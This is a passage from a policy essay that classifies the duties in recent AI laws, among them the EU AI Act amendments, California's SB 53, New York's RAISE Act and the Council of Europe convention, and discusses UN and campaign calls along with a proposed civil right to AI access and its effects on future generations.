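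A month earlier, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for common safety limits on AI and independent checks that companies observe them (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government on 14 September for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee had heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and about workers whom software flagged for discipline without good reason. It found that large developers could too easily pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems.

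The committee wants to place responsibility on whoever can best prevent the harm. This is a sensible way to carry out a duty to protect. A small employer that buys a hiring tool usually can't examine the model, while the developer can test it once on behalf of all its customers. But the employer should remain responsible for its own choices, such as dismissing someone without checking the software's output. The committee can't make law, and the government must respond to its recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

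On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can't impose such a framework, and states would be free to ignore a declaration. A treaty could do more, especially for people who can't sue the country whose companies endanger them. If its inspectors could examine training runs in both the United States and China, the teenager in Lisbon would have some protection from models built where no European court can help her.

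## Do AI laws require people to refrain, to take precautions or to improve lives?

Most provisions in AI laws are bans or precautions. A few require someone to improve people's lives, but they tend to be vague, depend on money that nobody has to provide, or benefit companies more than the public. The table classifies the main provisions of four texts as they stood in early December 2026:

- the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026
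- SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027
- the Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it

| Provision | Who must act | Type of duty | Who is protected | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5: ten banned practices | Organisations that sell or use AI | Negative, and partly precautionary | People whom AI would manipulate, score, watch or depict | National authorities |
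| EU AI Act, Article 55: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Developers of the most capable models | Precautionary | The public | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy | Organisations that sell or use AI | Mainly precautionary | Staff, and people on whom they use AI | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 57: supervised test environments | Member states | Mainly a duty to improve | AI companies, especially small ones | European Commission |
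| SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Precautionary | The public | California's Attorney General |
| SB 53: no false statements about catastrophic risk | Frontier developers | Negative | The public | California's Attorney General |
| SB 53: no retaliation against whistleblowers | Frontier developers | Negative | Safety staff, and the public through them | Those staff, in court |
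| SB 53: plan for a public computing cluster | A state consortium | Duty to improve, if the state provides money | Researchers and the public | Nobody named |
| RAISE Act: safety frameworks and incident reports | Large frontier developers | Precautionary | The public | New York's Attorney General |
| AI convention: managing risks | States | Duty to protect, and precautionary for their own AI | People whose rights AI could affect | No international court |
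| AI convention: digital skills | States | Duty to improve | The whole population | No international court |

Counting rows is a poor way to compare the three kinds of duty, since one row contains ten bans. The last column shows that regulators can enforce almost every duty on a company, while the duties to improve lives have weaker enforcement or none.

### Bans that require safeguards

The EU's ten bans cover practices such as manipulating people into harmful decisions and building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the two added in July, which cover AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus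 Regulation on AI* (2026).

A company breaks these bans if it sells a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably make them and lacks adequate safeguards. A company that sells an ordinary image generator therefore has to filter requests and respond to reports of misuse, so its negative duty requires it to take precautions. Customers have a simpler duty. They break the bans only if they use a system to make such images, so a photographer who edits landscapes with a badly filtered image generator does not break them.

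Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", such as a serious danger to public health or safety across the EU. The law presumes that a model is capable of posing such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The article doesn't set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model, but the Commission can demand that a company withdraw one. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

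The same amendments weakened the AI literacy duty. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies.

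The EU has also delayed some precautions. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. The EU's reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Those obstacles are real, but someone rejected by a badly tested system in early 2027 will have less protection than the EU originally promised.

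### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires precautions but doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

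Each company decides which capabilities are dangerous. If it breaks its framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty but leaves the company a lot of control over what it promises. That is still an improvement, because a company can no longer quietly abandon a safety measure.

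Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state's emergency office must review the companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports stay confidential, though the office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

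Under this law, only employees responsible for managing serious risks can sue, and only if a company punishes or silences them for reporting a danger. A Fresno resident whom the model might kill cannot sue, but she still benefits if an engineer, who probably knows far more about the danger than she does, can safely warn the Attorney General.

SB 53 also contains a plan to benefit the public, which the Governor of California (2025) listed under "Innovation", beside the law's safety duties. A consortium of 14 members must design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people access to the computing power that AI research needs, but the law doesn't require anyone to build it. Unlike the safety duties, this part of the law takes effect only once the state funds it. The consortium was still preparing its statewide assessment on 1 December 2026, according to StateScoop's *California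 researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Its report is due by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium will dissolve.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later agreed on a version without that ban. It largely follows California's law, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. New York replaced a negative duty with precautionary ones. A company that carefully documents a danger and releases the model anyway may have obeyed the act, although victims could still sue it under ordinary liability law.

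### Duties on governments

The AI convention requires states to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider banning uses they judge incompatible with these. States must also promote digital skills throughout the population. The treaty lets them choose how to deal with private companies and exempts activities that protect national security. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

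The other laws have similar gaps. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that sells an unsafe chatbot therefore faces more AI-specific rules than an army that uses an unsafe targeting system. Human rights law and the laws of war still apply to the army, but these AI laws add little to them.

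### Where future generations appear

None of the four texts mentions future generations. The EU AI Act comes closest. It refers throughout to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose preamble includes duties to future generations, and one of the act's recitals mentions monitoring AI's long-term effects on society. The convention's preamble mentions sustainable development as something AI could promote.

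Unborn people can still benefit from these laws. If a company guards a model well enough to prevent its theft in 2027, nobody can use a stolen copy to kill a person born in 2040. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets no limit on when the victims were born. But the harm must come from a single incident, so the definition excludes slow declines, such as the worsening schools in the fast rollout.

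Evidence may also disappear before future victims need it. Under SB 53, a company that removes secrets from a published safety document has to keep the full version for only five years. The EU requires the European representatives of foreign developers to keep technical documents for ten years after a model goes on sale. If a model released in 2027 injures someone in 2060, both periods will have ended decades earlier. Requiring companies to deposit the documents in a public archive would cost little and would help future victims, who can't request them now.

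### Three calls without legal force

Campaigners have asked for stricter bans than legislatures have passed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for, which might include controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human permission. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published a month later, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

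Governments and companies made a more modest commitment in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web describes the call's terms in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Instrument | Main demand or promise | Type of duty | Who signed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call | An international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement | Mainly negative | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | End of 2026 |
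| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until its two conditions hold | Negative | More than 100,000 people | None |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | Precautionary | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | None |

Most people who signed the calls for bans wouldn't have to stop anything themselves, and the companies that would have to stop signed only the Paris Call. We therefore shouldn't take 100,000 signatures as evidence that AI developers are ready to accept a ban. This doesn't discredit either group, since people living near a factory may reasonably ask it to stop polluting.

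The red lines call will almost certainly miss its deadline. In late November 2026, António Guterres was still asking countries to agree on a global framework within another year. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves, so it is unclear who could lift the ban.

Critics of the Paris Call rightly complain that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could decide that outside testing wasn't "appropriate" for its riskiest model and still claim to have kept its word. A promise to let outsiders test every frontier model for 30 days before release would be much easier to check. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so even full compliance would leave out many of the most important developers. The shared alerts could still be useful, since the incident reports that SB 53 requires go to officials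 in California, not to a health ministry in Paris.

None of the three requires anyone to share AI's benefits.

### A duty that residents can't invoke

In North Carolina, state agencies must notify people who may be affected by their use of AI. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that the policy containing this duty also disclaims creating any enforceable right. They call this an agency duty without an "affected-person right". They read 49 documents from 19 states, most of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council.

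Suppose an agency uses software to flag suspicious applications for food aid, and a mother loses her benefits after the software flags her by mistake. She can appeal to the county, then the state and finally a court, as anyone refused benefits can. But if the agency never tells her about the software, she has little reason to question it, and she can't use the policy to make the agency tell her.

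The duty still has some value, since officials often follow rules that nobody can sue them for breaking, and a governor can discipline those who don't. But it is fragile. Gaikwad and colleagues describe how the US federal government told its agencies in 2024 to notify people affected by their AI systems, then dropped the requirement in 2025. It still required agencies to list the AI they use, so officials could see which systems the government was running.

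Colorado chose a middle course when it replaced its AI law in May 2026. Consumers will be entitled to notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce these rights. This is better than an internal policy because someone outside the organisation can act, though a consumer whose case is too small to interest the attorney general may still get nothing.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn that public lists and plans could make people trust a government's AI before they can challenge it, but they don't claim that this has happened in North Carolina. The state planned to open a feedback channel for residents in December 2026 and to start disclosing AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, so it may soon be possible to tell whether it has. Their study covers one state in depth and includes no interviews with ordinary residents, so it can't show how often agencies fail to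 give notice.

### Why duties to improve are weaker

The new EU rules give only limited support to the explanation that bans are easier to define. Lawmakers needed a very long paragraph to explain the bans on sexual images, with exceptions for cartoons and mammograms, and what counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard is still open to dispute. Duties to improve lives can be precise enough for anyone to check whether they have been met. For example, the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one supervised environment for testing new AI running by 2 August 2027, alone or with other states, and to give small companies free access.

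Enforcement is a better but still incomplete explanation. A regulator can fine a company for selling a banned system, but judges are reluctant to tell a legislature how to spend money. Yet courts can enforce a positive duty once a law specifies who is entitled to what. The mother in North Carolina, for example, can go to court if the state wrongly refuses her food aid.

It may also be harder to decide who should owe a duty to improve. Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina's enforcement provisions, both enacted and proposed, applied to offenders, creators and developers. For example, people who make AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children commit a felony. Unequal access to AI has no single culprit, and the state responds to it with training and other programmes. But the lack of a culprit doesn't explain why residents have so few AI-specific rights against the agencies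 that decide their benefits, since it is clear which agency made each decision. Nor does it explain why the California consortium, which has 14 members and a due date, has no duty to build the cluster.

Cost probably explains more of this pattern. Safety frameworks cost the state little because a few rich companies pay for them, whereas a public computing cluster needs money from taxpayers. Cost may also explain why the EU weakened the literacy duty, which fell on thousands of small companies. Since cost can weaken precautions too, lawmakers may simply prefer duties that somebody else can afford, and the pattern doesn't show that they accept the harm-benefit asymmetry.

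The table also makes governments look less generous than they are, because it covers only laws about AI. A hospital that buys a good AI screening tool may be fulfilling a duty under health law, and a school may teach children to use AI under an education law that doesn't mention AI.

### What budgets and markets leave out

Markets can spread AI quickly. A company that wants more customers has good reason to offer a cheap or free version and to translate its chatbot into Portuguese, even if no law requires it. But it has little reason to serve people who can't pay and whom advertisers don't want to reach. One member of North Carolina's council told Gaikwad and colleagues that a fast internet cable to someone's porch is no help if they can't afford the connection or a laptop.

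Public budgets can fill some of these gaps and can be more effective than grand declarations. As another council member observed, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". But a legislature can withdraw the money the following year, and a person who loses access usually has no claim to it. People who will be born in 2060 have even less influence because they cannot yet buy anything or vote.

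Leaving improvement to budgets has an important advantage, because nobody knows which AI services will be worth guaranteeing. If a law passed in 2023 had given everyone a right to the best chatbot of that year, governments might now be paying for an obsolete system instead of hiring nurses. Enforceable duties make more sense for benefits already backed by good evidence, such as the breast cancer screening tool tested in Sweden. For less certain benefits, the law could require governments to publish a plan with dates and explain any they miss.

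### A civil right to AI

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stronger duty. It notes that the EU AI Act gives citizens no right of access to AI services, and argues that the law should guarantee fair access now while limiting energy use for future generations. One reason it gives is that AI models learned from books, research and websites that the public produced. It compares AI to public libraries, which let everyone use society's knowledge.

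This argument supports sharing the benefits of AI, but not necessarily through free access. A novelist also learns from library books but doesn't owe the public a free novel. Taxing AI companies to pay for schools might be a fairer return. Crowcroft and colleagues argue more convincingly that people increasingly need AI to study, find work and deal with public services. If a jobseeker can't apply for work without an AI tool, she needs access regardless of how the model was trained, though a basic free service might be enough.

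They expect access to shrink as demand outgrows the supply of energy and network capacity, with companies rationing AI through prices and subscriptions. They suggest sharing access by rules such as max-min fairness, which gives as much as possible to whoever gets least. If a system can answer 100 questions an hour and three people want to ask 20, 40 and 80, they get 20, 40 and 40. The rule is harder to apply to people in 2100 because nobody knows how many questions they will want to ask.

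The coming shortage may be less severe than Crowcroft and colleagues suggest. They imagine 1.47 billion phone users each sending 60 requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion requests a second in total. If each phone sent one request a minute instead, the total would be 3,600 times smaller.

Wider access to AI now doesn't always take something from future people. Suppose a country's free AI service uses 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If the power comes from solar panels, people in 2100 will lose very little, because using sunlight now doesn't reduce how much they will have. If it comes from coal, at about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the service will emit 20 million tonnes a year, and much of that will still be warming the planet in 2100. The duty not to harm future people is therefore mainly a reason to generate the electricity cleanly, and only sometimes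 a reason to limit access.

When clean power is scarce, the two aims conflict. A government could then prioritize uses such as medical advice over making films for fun, since a duty to protect people from disease is usually stronger than a duty to entertain them. It could also limit total emissions before dividing up access.

If access to AI became a civil right, a student who lost it could sue, but people who will be born in 2100 could not sue today over emissions from the coal burned to power AI. Judges might then order governments to expand access year after year without hearing the case for limiting emissions. The proposal would reverse the usual pattern in AI law, because living people could enforce a duty to improve their lives more easily than future people could enforce a duty not to harm them. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to create the right and the limit on emissions together,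 and give a public body the power to sue on behalf of people not yet born.
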